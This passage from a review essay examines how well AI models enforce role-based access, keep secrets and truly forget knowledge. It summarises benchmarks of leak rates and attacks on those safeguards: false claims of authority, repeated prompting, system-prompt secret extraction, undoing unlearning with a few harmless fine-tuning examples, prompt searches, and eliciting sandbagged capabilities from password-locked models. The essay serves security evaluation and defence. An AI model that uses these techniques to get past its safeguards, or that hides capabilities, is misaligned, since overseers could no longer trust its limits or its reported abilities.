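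These concerns are sensible, but acting on them can exclude people because of where they live. A hospital's security team in an excluded country may face the same attackers as one in Ohio without getting the same help. The Specialized tier also depends on the US government, which could be a problem for countries that don't want Washington deciding which of their power companies may test their own systems. However, access does extend beyond the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access to Mythos.

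Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and review applications by hand where local certificates don't exist. This would help individual researchers, but reviews take time. In early December, high demand was already delaying Anthropic's decisions on the Red Team tier beyond its two-week target.

### Privacy

Identity checks also connect people's names to their questions. Wybitul warns that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools that let developers study usage without reading individual conversations. The records are especially sensitive in cybersecurity. A power company that uses Mythos to test its network may produce a list of flaws it hasn't fixed, and a thief who found that list in the developer's logs could use it without a model's help.

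A developer that stores nothing can't review past activity for misuse, so privacy and monitoring conflict. Anthropic is working on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. This should reduce the damage from a break-in at Anthropic. It might also make it easier for a dishonest insider at the customer to tamper with the evidence, depending on who can change the records.

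### Risk assessments that leave out trusted users

Developers usually test how much a dangerous person could accomplish with the public version of a model. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research organization GovAI, finds that trusted access programs receive less consistent attention. Evaluating the biological risks of these programs is one of its five priorities.

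The omission matters because tests of the public version include the filters that a trusted tier loosens. A developer could show that strangers get almost no help with a pathogen and still know little about what a malicious person in a trusted program could do. To estimate that risk, it would have to test the model as vetted users receive it and estimate how often its vetting admits the wrong person. Anthropic's program page explains the vetting at length but gives no such error rate. If a program admits 2,000 people and 1 in 1,000 of them means harm, two malicious users have the less restricted model.

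## How often role-aware models answer the wrong person

A hospital can verify every login correctly and still leak a diagnosis if its model gives a clerk an answer meant for a clinician. Supporters of role-conditioned refusal accept that a trained boundary will sometimes fail, but they disagree with critics about how often and whether it is reliable enough to count as access control. In their own tests, SudoLM and Chain-of-Authorization had false permit rates from near zero to 17 percent, depending on the model and the material.

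### Database questions under four roles

Database questions make a convenient test because each has a correct query, which names the tables and columns it needs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) used Spider and BIRD, two public collections of plain questions for a model to turn into SQL, the standard database query language. The researchers gave each database four roles: one could read everything, one only some tables, one all tables but only some columns, and one very little. Ordinary code compared the correct query with each role's permissions to decide whether the model should answer or refuse. This gave about 19,600 test cases for Spider and about 35,800 for BIRD, which has more complex databases.

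They scored the refusals by F1. Precision, P, is the share of refusals that were correct, and recall, R, is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The false permit rate is 1 − recall, so models with the same F1 can leak at very different rates. Suppose a test has 100 forbidden requests and 100 permitted ones. A model that refuses 90 of the forbidden requests and 30 of the permitted ones has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.82. A model that refuses 75 forbidden requests and 8 permitted ones also has an F1 of 0.82, but it answers 25 forbidden requests, compared with 10 for the first model.

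Klisura and colleagues compared three designs. In the simplest, the model read the role's permissions in its prompt and either wrote a query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query without considering permissions, and a second model, the verifier, checked the query against them. In the third, they fine-tuned a model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The table gives refusal F1 for the first two designs when the prompt included no worked examples.

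| Model writing the query | Spider: prompt only | Spider: with verifier | BIRD: prompt only | BIRD: with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The verifier helped every model. It was GPT-4o-mini in each case, which probably explains why the models' scores with it are so similar. When Llama 3.1 checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider instead, F1 fell to 0.675 because almost half of the refusals were wrong. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and checked the queries, recall on Spider was 0.862, so about 14 percent of forbidden requests still got through.

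Fine-tuning worked best when the model was tested on data like its training data. Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral on Spider, and it scored 0.933 on new Spider questions, letting through about 7 percent of forbidden requests. On BIRD, which it hadn't trained on, it scored 0.663 and let through about 19 percent of forbidden requests, and 44 percent of its refusals were wrong. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its current records would therefore have to test it again after adding a new department's database.

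The models also did worse with longer policies. On BIRD, the verifier design scored 0.90 when the permissions averaged 2,700 characters and 0.69 when they averaged 22,700. It isn't clear whether the extra errors were leaks. Recall on the long policies was 0.974, which implies that the verifier missed only 2.6 percent of forbidden requests and that its errors were mostly refusals of permitted ones. But the paper also reports a false permit rate of 33 percent for the same test, and the two figures can't both be right. The fine-tuned Mistral's reported F1 on long policies is also mathematically impossible, because it is higher than both its precision and its recall. The decline appears in all three designs, so it is probably real, but the leak rates for long policies are unreliable.

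Mistral sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway. With large databases, models also referred to columns that didn't exist, which made it harder to match the query to the policy.

Klisura and colleagues also tried OrgAccess, a benchmark of ordinary office requests. For each request, a model decides whether the user's permissions allow it fully, partly or not at all. Easy requests involve one permission, and hard ones involve five. GPT-4o-mini's average F1 across the three decisions was 0.29 on easy requests and 0.20 on hard ones. A second step that checked the first answer raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.25. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three answers were equally common, so the model had hardly learned the task. The vague middle category may explain some of the low scores, but without the second step, the model never correctly recognized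 a hard request that was fully allowed. Klisura and colleagues note that GPT-4.1, a stronger model, also struggled to combine several rules.

All these models are small or old by 2026 standards. But even with a better model, the database test would be limited evidence for trained boundaries, because the code that produced the answer key could also check the model's queries without any of these errors. A learned boundary is more useful for free-form answers, such as a summary of a patient's notes, where no list of columns shows what the answer reveals.

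### Outsiders and colleagues

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* tested models on general office questions in two invented organizations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervises 19 people directly. In the other, four department managers sit between the chief executive and the staff, and each manager inherits the permissions of the people below them. Almheiri and colleagues trained some models only to grant or deny access and others to write the answer or a refusal. Each test had 500 permitted requests and 500 forbidden ones.

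Of the forbidden requests, 100 came from roles that didn't exist in the organization. The language models trained only to grant or deny access rejected nearly all of these. Another 300 came from real employees with the wrong role, and the same models rejected only about 70 percent of them on average. The models that wrote full answers did somewhat worse, rejecting between 50 and 76 percent.

A model can probably reject outsiders by learning which role names are familiar. Rejecting a colleague, which is mostly what need-to-know involves, requires knowing what that colleague's job covers. Restricting a topic for everybody was much easier. Almheiri and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse questions about politics, weapons and similar subjects from all employees, and it refused them more than 99 percent of the time.

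They also added false claims of authority to forbidden requests, such as a user claiming to ask on behalf of the chief executive. The same small Llama model resisted 70 percent of these requests, and 87 percent after training on examples of such claims. That still leaves a 13 percent chance of success per request. If attempts were independent, a user would have an even chance of succeeding within five tries.

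No language model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, so the 70 percent figure is weak evidence of what a leading model could learn. The study does show that a model can score well overall yet enforce boundaries between colleagues poorly. On one of the datasets, the best language model was right 89 percent of the time but wrongly granted a quarter of the forbidden requests.

### Larger models and harder databases

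Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, though the newest date from 2025. They used Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which is harder and also includes requests to change data. An AI model proposed realistic roles for each of 53 databases, and four human experts reviewed the roles. Each tested model received the user's permissions in its prompt. The table gives the violation rate, the share of all requests on which the model broke the access rules.

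| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b, specialized for SQL | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

These rates make the boundary look stronger than it was, because the total includes requests that the user had permission to make. About 47 percent of the requests in Spider were forbidden, 65 percent in BIRD and 76 percent in LiveSQLBench. If all of GPT-5's violations came from forbidden requests, it broke the rules on about 6 percent of the forbidden requests in Spider, 16 percent in BIRD and 23 percent in LiveSQLBench.

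Many violations revealed no forbidden data. Fei and colleagues counted a violation whenever the model wrote a query when it should have refused, even if the query used only permitted columns. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations per run of 1,534 requests. Of these, 126 used only permitted columns, so the user would get a wrong or incomplete answer but no secret. About 69 queries used real forbidden columns, which is roughly 7 percent of the forbidden requests.

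When Fei and colleagues removed the names of forbidden columns from the prompt, GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD rose from 12.7 to 26.8 percent, because the model tried to answer anyway. It guessed the real names of forbidden columns in 144 queries per run.

Fine-tuning reduced violations but made models refuse too much. Fei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter SQL model on Spider examples with roles. Its violation rate fell from 50 to 6 percent on Spider and from 66 to 14 percent on BIRD. But the share of permitted questions that it answered correctly and within the rules also fell, from 61 to 45 percent on Spider and from 38 to 17 percent on BIRD. Klisura and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral also refused too often on BIRD. Both studies suggest that small models learn to refuse more readily than they learn the rule.

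Fei and colleagues want the database to keep enforcing permissions, rather than leave the final decision to the model, so a forbidden query produces an error instead of a leak. A role-aware model is still useful because it can explain the refusal or find a permitted query that answers the question.

### Keeping one person's secrets from another

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models as gatekeepers for sensitive material such as a salary database. An HR director might ask for total salary spending while an engineer asks about possible pay cuts. Some users without permission falsely claim to have it or impersonate someone else. Each model receives two scores out of 100: privacy, for how well it avoids unauthorized disclosure, and utility, for how well it helps authorized users.

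| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.6 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.9 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked, but it often failed to help the people it was supposed to help. Formatting mistakes may account for some of those failures, since malformed or empty replies got no credit. GLM-5.3, a model with published weights, did well on both measures, so strong privacy doesn't require losing that much utility. None of these models had special training for the test. A company that trained one of them on its own roles might get better results, but studies of role training have mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. SudoLLM is an exception, but it used GPT-4o, which is now old.

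In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) trained models to adjust how much detail they give each role. An intern might learn that sales are growing, while an executive gets the figures and the acquisition plans. The training rewarded suitable detail and penalized revealing restricted facts. Another AI model judged the answers and counted paraphrases and rounded numbers as leaks, which an exact-match test would miss.

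With this training, Qwen-2.5-14B leaked in 6 percent of answers about company records and 10 percent of answers about clinical notes. When the same model learned only whether to answer or refuse, it leaked in more than half of its answers on both, because nothing limited the detail once it had decided to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same training as Qwen to limit detail, still leaked in 38 percent of the clinical answers. Srivastav and colleagues assumed that the system had already verified the user's role, and they didn't test attempts to forge it.

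Assistants leak secrets much more often while doing another task than when someone asks for the secret. *HEAMS* (2026) gave assistants 729 tasks involving personal facts, some of which they shouldn't share. Assistants with stored information about the user leaked forbidden facts in 58 to 72 percent of tasks, compared with 3 percent for an assistant without memory. One system reduced its rate from 58 to 32 percent by retrieving only the facts each task needed, though it also shared slightly fewer permitted facts. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), AI agents passed protected details to other programs in 60 of 120 sessions, and every model setup did so at least once.

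Earlier work found that a model can state a privacy rule and still break it. *MuPPET* (2026) describes this gap in the results of ConfAIDE, a 2024 test of whether models keep secrets. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that in PrivacyLens, another 2024 test, the leading models of the time leaked private information in more than 25 percent of interactions and often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question about it. A hospital that tests its model only by asking it for diagnoses would therefore miss cases where the model includes a diagnosis in a letter to an insurer.

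Later training can also weaken a boundary that passed its tests. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can lead it to share private details where they don't belong. In one example, the model mentions a family inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Fifty attempts

With a false permit rate of 2 percent, the chance of at least one leak in 50 independent attempts is

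1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose the model always reveals the same 2 percent of its secrets and never reveals the rest. Asking 50 times about one secret chosen at random then succeeds 2 percent of the time, the same as asking once. Or suppose a tenth of the secrets each have a 20 percent chance of leaking per attempt, and the others never leak. The average is still 2 percent, but asking 50 times about a random secret succeeds about 10 percent of the time, because 50 attempts almost always expose a secret that can leak.

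Most tests in this area can't distinguish these cases. Klisura and colleagues, for instance, set their models to choose the most likely next word every time, so repeating a question should give the same answer. Their error rates therefore measure how failures vary from question to question and provide little information about repeated attempts at one question. However, an attacker who will accept any secret can ask for 50 different ones. The chance of at least one leak is then about 64 percent, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

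Attempts can also become more successful as a conversation continues. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. If the score is roughly the share of conversations without a leak, ten independent rounds at the initial rate would have left it at 97. The earlier rounds therefore seem to have made later leaks more likely, perhaps because the users kept pressing and their earlier messages remained in the model's input. The score for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, fell from 97 to 82 in five rounds. A developer could partly counter this by starting a new conversation after a refusal, though a user can repeat the same arguments there.

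Users can share a prompt that gets past a model's restrictions, so a rare failure may become common after someone discovers it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tested this kind of risk by giving each model a secret and instructing the model to protect it. A model failed if it revealed the secret in at least one conversation. About eight in ten failed, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would succeed, but it is a better guide to what a determined user can do.

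An organization that wants to keep the chance of a leak in 50 independent attempts below 1 percent needs a model with a false permit rate of about 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model is that reliable, the organization would have to test roughly 15,000 independent forbidden requests and see no false permits, compared with the 500 per test that Almheiri and colleagues used.

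If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of causing a leak, locking an account after five refusals reduces the overall chance from about 64 percent over 50 attempts to about 10 percent. A second check also helps if it fails on different requests from the first. One that independently missed 5 percent of the leaks would reduce the chance over 50 attempts to about 5 percent. Anthropic's first filters let through a similar share of attack prompts, though such filters are worse at protecting confidential facts.

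### Compared with people and misconfigured systems

Defenders of trained boundaries can reply that critics compare the model with a perfect database, which few organizations have. A receptionist may give a diagnosis to a caller who sounds like a doctor, and an administrator may share a folder with the whole company by mistake. If the existing system answers 3 percent of forbidden requests, a model that answers 2 percent would be an improvement.

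This argument is reasonable, but nobody has shown that models do better than human staff or a company's real file system. The studies by Klisura, Fei, Yang and their colleagues all compared models with an answer key, and none tested the same requests on either alternative.

Another problem with the argument is that the model would often add to the existing errors rather than replace them. It gets each user's role from the hospital's ordinary user directory, so if the directory lists a clerk as a clinician, the model will treat the clerk as one. It would also make mistakes of its own. But it could prevent some leaks, for example by recognizing a diagnosis in an email that everyone can open.

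A hospital could write 5,000 realistic requests, half of them forbidden, and have independent reviewers decide what each requester needs to know without looking at the existing access lists. For a fair comparison, it would then give the same requests to the trained model, to the staff who handle records, and to a retrieval system using the hospital's real lists, including their errors. Each would receive 2,500 forbidden requests, so error rates of 1 and 2 percent would mean wrongly allowing about 25 and 50 of them, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

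Some requesters should ask once, and others should keep trying with new wordings and false claims of authority. The hospital should also record false refusals, how serious each leak was, and whether anyone noticed it. A suspicious records clerk may warn colleagues about a caller, but staff may not hear about a model's 49 refusals unless the hospital has set up alerts.

The number of leaks also depends on the number of requests. If employees find the model easier to ask than the staff and send it ten times as many forbidden requests, the same error rate produces ten times as many leaks.

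## Whether withheld knowledge can be recovered

A diagnosis can still be in a model's weights even if a hospital's tests show that the model almost never reveals it to a clerk. Someone who can retrain the model might recover the diagnosis when no prompt can. Critics of role training and unlearning argue that both methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. Supporters reply that newer methods do remove it, or that hiding it is enough when users can't access the weights.

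### Models that need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. This is a close laboratory analogue of a role boundary. For example, they trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model to write good programs when given the password and to copy a 1-billion-parameter model's poor programs otherwise. The password does the same job as SudoLM's key, except that without it a locked model gives a bad answer, while SudoLM refuses.

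Researchers can confirm that these models still have the ability by entering the password and measuring their full performance. They can then test how much of that performance they can recover without the password. They tried this with programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice exam questions.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a program.

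Fine-tuning on examples from one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. These results suggest that if a hospital gave its clinicians one password and its finance office another, someone who fine-tuned the model on a few finance answers could unlock the medical answers too.

Recovery was incomplete in some cases:

- On explaining errors in code, the unlocked models never matched their performance with the password, probably because they couldn't imitate the example answers well.
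- When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model became better than that model but often stayed well below its own best.
- Examples from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked did little to unlock the subjects they had.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no good answers to train the locked model on but can recognize one. The attacker had the model write many answers, then trained it on the ones that passed. One version, which generated and graded 32,000 answers over 50 rounds, recovered most of the performance on programming. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. It failed completely on a locked model that wrote only random text.

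To test whether these locks were weak because they had been added to finished models, the researchers trained some tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to be locked from the start. Unlocking those took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

A company selling a role-trained model could fairly object that Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist attack. Some later studies test a harder target by adding circuit breaking, which also scrambles the model's activations when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovers hidden abilities by changing activations, using only about 40 pairs of examples. The method worked on ordinary password-locked models but reached its limits on circuit-broken ones. It also takes its reference activations from the model running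 with the password, so it is more useful to an auditor who has the password than to a thief who doesn't.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids that requirement. It starts from the observation that writing the opening words of a locked model's reply partly restores the hidden ability, without training or examples. Saha and colleagues tried the same technique against sudoLLM. It nearly always failed on GPT-4o but often worked on GPT-4.1-mini.

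### Bringing out old knowledge or teaching new knowledge

If a model gives a forbidden answer after fine-tuning, it may have contained the answer all along, or the fine-tuning may have added it. Only the first case shows that the boundary left the knowledge in place. The amount of fine-tuning needed to produce the answer is one clue to which case applies.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, tested how much of the performance gap between pretrained models and fully fine-tuned versions they could close by training only a small, random set of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed as much as half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. By comparison, each removable module in Roland and colleagues' main GRAM experiment has 49.2 million weights. The weights trained in the 2025 study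 are too few to store much new knowledge, so they must mostly give access to what the model already had. However, nobody had trained these models to hide anything.

Another measure, excess description length, counts the useful information that a model takes from its training examples. In the form that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives, it is the area between the training curve and the final level of error:

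EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L*).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th example, in bits, and L* is its loss on new questions after training. Suppose L* is 0.2. A model that already has the knowledge might have losses of 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 on its first four examples, and stay at 0.2 after that. Its EDL is 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 bits. A model that has to learn the subject might also start at 2.0 but improve by only 0.01 per example. It takes 180 examples to reach 0.2, and its EDL is about 160 bits.

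*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance. This fits the password-locked models well. Counting bits is less helpful for a single fact, such as a clinic code or a yes-or-no diagnosis, because the fact is only a few bits long and teaching it takes as little information as unlocking it.

### Deeb and Roger's test

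Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to test for isolated facts. They use the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948, as an example. If a model has truly forgotten the year, its weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from those of a model that had read 1949 instead. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning method, they write this as

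I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The condition resembles noninterference, but it applies to the weights instead of the answers that users see.

Nobody can check that condition directly, so the test uses many facts, none of which helps anyone guess the others. In one version, a developer makes a model forget the years of 785 events. The attacker then gets 628 of the years, retrains the model on them, and asks it about the other 157.

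Learning when one treaty took effect doesn't reveal when an unrelated earthquake happened. If unlearning removed the years from the model, it should still be guessing on the 157 events left out of the retraining, and get about 25 percent correct with four options. If unlearning only trained it to answer such questions badly, retraining on some events can undo that for all of them, and the model can again give the correct years for the 157. An ordinary relearning test can't distinguish these two cases because it retrains the model on the same facts used in the test.

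Deeb and Roger report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The study tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. After unlearning, each model kept at least 95 percent of its accuracy on other material. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. This knowledge included event years, exam subjects and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed.

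That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent and the unlearned one 61.6 percent, the recovery rate would be 88 percent. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 45 and 36.6, so the attacker would have recovered about 81 percent of the knowledge, and unlearning would still be far from removing it.

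Stronger unlearning damaged the model without removing the facts. Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent, and retraining still brought back most of the years it had been made to forget.

To check that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers, they also used invented birthdays for invented people. A model that had not been trained on any of these birthdays was retrained on some of them and scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, not much better than guessing.

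The main exception also came from the birthdays, which were invented, so the researchers had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning before making it forget them. RMU still only hid them, but the other two methods seem to have removed most of the information. Their recovery rates were below 35 percent, and guessing alone would give about 25 percent if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays.

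This matters for hospitals and agencies, since they would usually add their records by fine-tuning too. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. But they had only one dataset of this kind, and when they deliberately built a model that kept the birthdays in its early layers and hid them in its later ones, retraining raised its accuracy from 35 to 83 percent. A hospital that still has the model from before the fine-tuning can avoid relying on unlearning by going back to that model or switching off the adapter that learned the records.

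A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the facts are still in the weights, but a low one doesn't prove that they are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, undoing that for 628 facts might not expose the other 157. The test also doesn't work for skills such as hacking, because nobody can split a skill into pieces that don't help with one another.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

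Unlearning is supposed to be safer than refusal because it leaves nothing to extract. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested this by attacking both in the same way. It used three modified versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 64.4 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly before modification. One version was trained with RMU, another with NPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers, and the third with direct preference optimization to refuse the questions. The software always took the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal couldn't hide knowledge that remained in the model.

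| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After training on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| With specially chosen text added to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| After changing activations but not weights | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The ten examples came from material the model was supposed to keep, such as general biology, and had no overlap with the hazardous subjects. They restored 92 percent of the score lost to RMU, 66 percent of the score lost to NPO and 80 percent of the score lost to refusal training. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models recovered completely. The examples couldn't have taught the models the answers, so the models must already have had the knowledge.

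RMU, the best-known unlearning method, was therefore easier to undo than ordinary refusal training. NPO was harder to undo than either, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it removes some knowledge more deeply. But NPO also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general exam, from 58.1 to 52.1 percent, while RMU lowered it by one point.

Unlearning beat refusal training on one test, which tries to read the answer from the model's middle layers before it reaches the output. The test recovered 48.2 percent of the answers from the refusal-trained model but only 31.8 percent from the model unlearned with RMU. However, RMU's protection failed after training on ten examples, so passing this test is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The same doubt applies to PINT, the newer unlearning method from Shkabrii and colleagues, because the main evidence that it removes knowledge comes from similar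 probes.

Li and colleagues had found that automated searches for prompts got only gibberish from unlearned models. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to the way unlearning works. Using only six questions, they found prompt text that raised scores across the whole test, though finding it required access to the weights. In conversation, the resulting model's replies were often wrong and overconfident, even when it picked the right option on the test.

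### Attempts at more durable unlearning

Newer methods are designed with these attacks in mind, and some of the results are encouraging. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), NPO alone lowered Zephyr's score on WMDP biology to about 26 percent. After relearning from 60 hazardous examples, the score rose to 63 percent with NPO alone, but to only 36 percent with the paper's added protection, BECON. That is still above chance, and an attacker may have many more than 60 examples.

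Lee and colleagues found that UNDO, which distills the model into a damaged copy of itself, resisted attacks at every strength they tried, but it takes much more compute than other unlearning methods.

*REBEL* (2026) reports worse results, using an automated search that improves its prompts over many rounds. On a set of four-option WMDP biology questions, two unlearned models looked safe under ordinary prompts, scoring near the 25 percent expected from guessing. The search succeeded against them 93 and 85 percent of the time without changing any weights. Some of that could be luck, because ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94 percent of the time. But the boundary has still failed if only some of the successes recovered real knowledge.

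Even a method that forgets very well at first can be fragile. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one test with TOFU's invented authors, while RMU scored 0.43. A high score means the model forgot the chosen authors and still answered other questions well. The paper acknowledges that BLADE does worse when someone retrains the model on the forgotten facts. That attack supplies the facts, so it doesn't show whether BLADE had hidden or removed them.

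The same problem affects the broadest comparison so far. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained protected models on WMDP's biology material and counted the steps until the models scored above 60 percent. All ten earlier defenses they compared failed once the attacker tried different learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. The table shows the results at the highest rate.

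| Model | Score before retraining | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no unlearning | 48.2% | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 46 |
| TAR, designed to resist retraining | 29.0% | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance* model with the strong filter | 40.8% | 126 |

The filtered model can't have recovered much virology, because it had read hardly any. It must have learned the answers from the attacker's material, or learned how to do well on the test without knowing them. Ordinary Llama also gained more than 10 points in ten steps. The step counts therefore combine recovering old knowledge, learning new material and practising the test, and all three may contribute to an unlearned model's 23 steps. The filtered model also has a different design from Llama, so its 126 steps aren't directly comparable with the other counts.

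Still, the filtered model resisted retraining longest, and at a third of that learning rate it had reached only 48 percent after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance through 10,000 steps, but they retrained on biology text that was less close to the test. Filtering removes the knowledge an attacker hopes to recover, but the attacker can still teach the model new material.

Rosati and colleagues then tried to make retraining fail. Their method, SpecDef, rescales some of the model's weights and adds layers that cancel the effect of the rescaling on its answers. Scores on general tests barely change, but ordinary fine-tuning becomes unstable and wrecks the model. When the rescaling was strong enough, SpecDef stopped every standard attack they tried.

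They also proved that an expert attacker who understands the defense can restore fast training by making the model larger. The extra size grows only in proportion to how much of the defense the attacker wants to undo. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. Such methods could still be useful against accidents and unskilled attackers.

### The methods against four adversaries

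The table combines these results with those for the other methods. "By design" marks an outcome that is expected from how a method works but that no experiment has tested directly. The cells use different measures, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Curious user | Persistent user | User who can fine-tune | Someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or role training | Models answered 0–17% of forbidden requests in developers' own tests | 13% of false claims of authority worked on a small model trained to resist them | 10 harmless examples restored 80% of the lost score | Same attacks, with no limit on attempts |
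| Unlearning | Near chance on WMDP | Searches for prompts succeeded 85–93% of the time | 10 harmless examples restored 92% (RMU) or 66% (NPO) | Same attacks; RMU passed 60% after 23 steps |
| Data filtering | Near chance on the stricter version of WMDP | By design, little to bring out, but the model can use facts the user supplies | Resisted 10,000 steps on biology text | Can teach the missing subject; under $80 for a protein model |
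| Separate weights, restricted part off | Close to a filtered model | LOCKET chose the right adapter for all 3,922 prompts | GRAM and adapters: close to a filtered model after half a million tokens | By design, no protection if the thief has the restricted part too |
| Retrieval | No forbidden passages in 300 questions | None from 90 manipulative prompts, but hidden instructions can leak permitted files | By design, the records aren't in the weights | By design, nothing to recover without the library |

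Refusal training and unlearning do much worse once the attacker can change the weights. The other three methods are less affected, because the model the attacker retrains has learned little or none of the restricted material.

Those three methods still depend on accurate labels and on keeping unauthorized users from accessing the restricted weights and documents. In nearly all the fine-tuning tests, researchers had direct access to the model's weights, so the results apply to customers only if a service lets them do similar training.

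### Models that stay on the developer's servers

Supporters of trained boundaries can reply that most of these attacks don't apply to a hosted model, because a clerk who types questions and reads answers cannot train the model. RMU's developers claimed protection only against people who use the model through its inputs and outputs. If the operator also limits attempts and reads the logs, hidden knowledge may be safe enough.

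This is a good reply for curious users and for many persistent ones. A hospital whose clerks can only chat with the model doesn't need to worry that they will fine-tune it on ten examples. The reply has less force against attacks through the prompt, because once someone with the weights of a published model has found text that unlocks it, anyone can paste that text into a chat window. A hospital that builds its assistant on a published model is more exposed to this than one that uses a model whose weights only the developer has.

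Fine-tuning services weaken the reply further. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) counts these services as a threat to closed models, though a milder one than direct access to the weights. A service can reject dangerous training examples, but the ten examples that undid RMU were harmless, so a filter for hazardous biology would not have flagged them.

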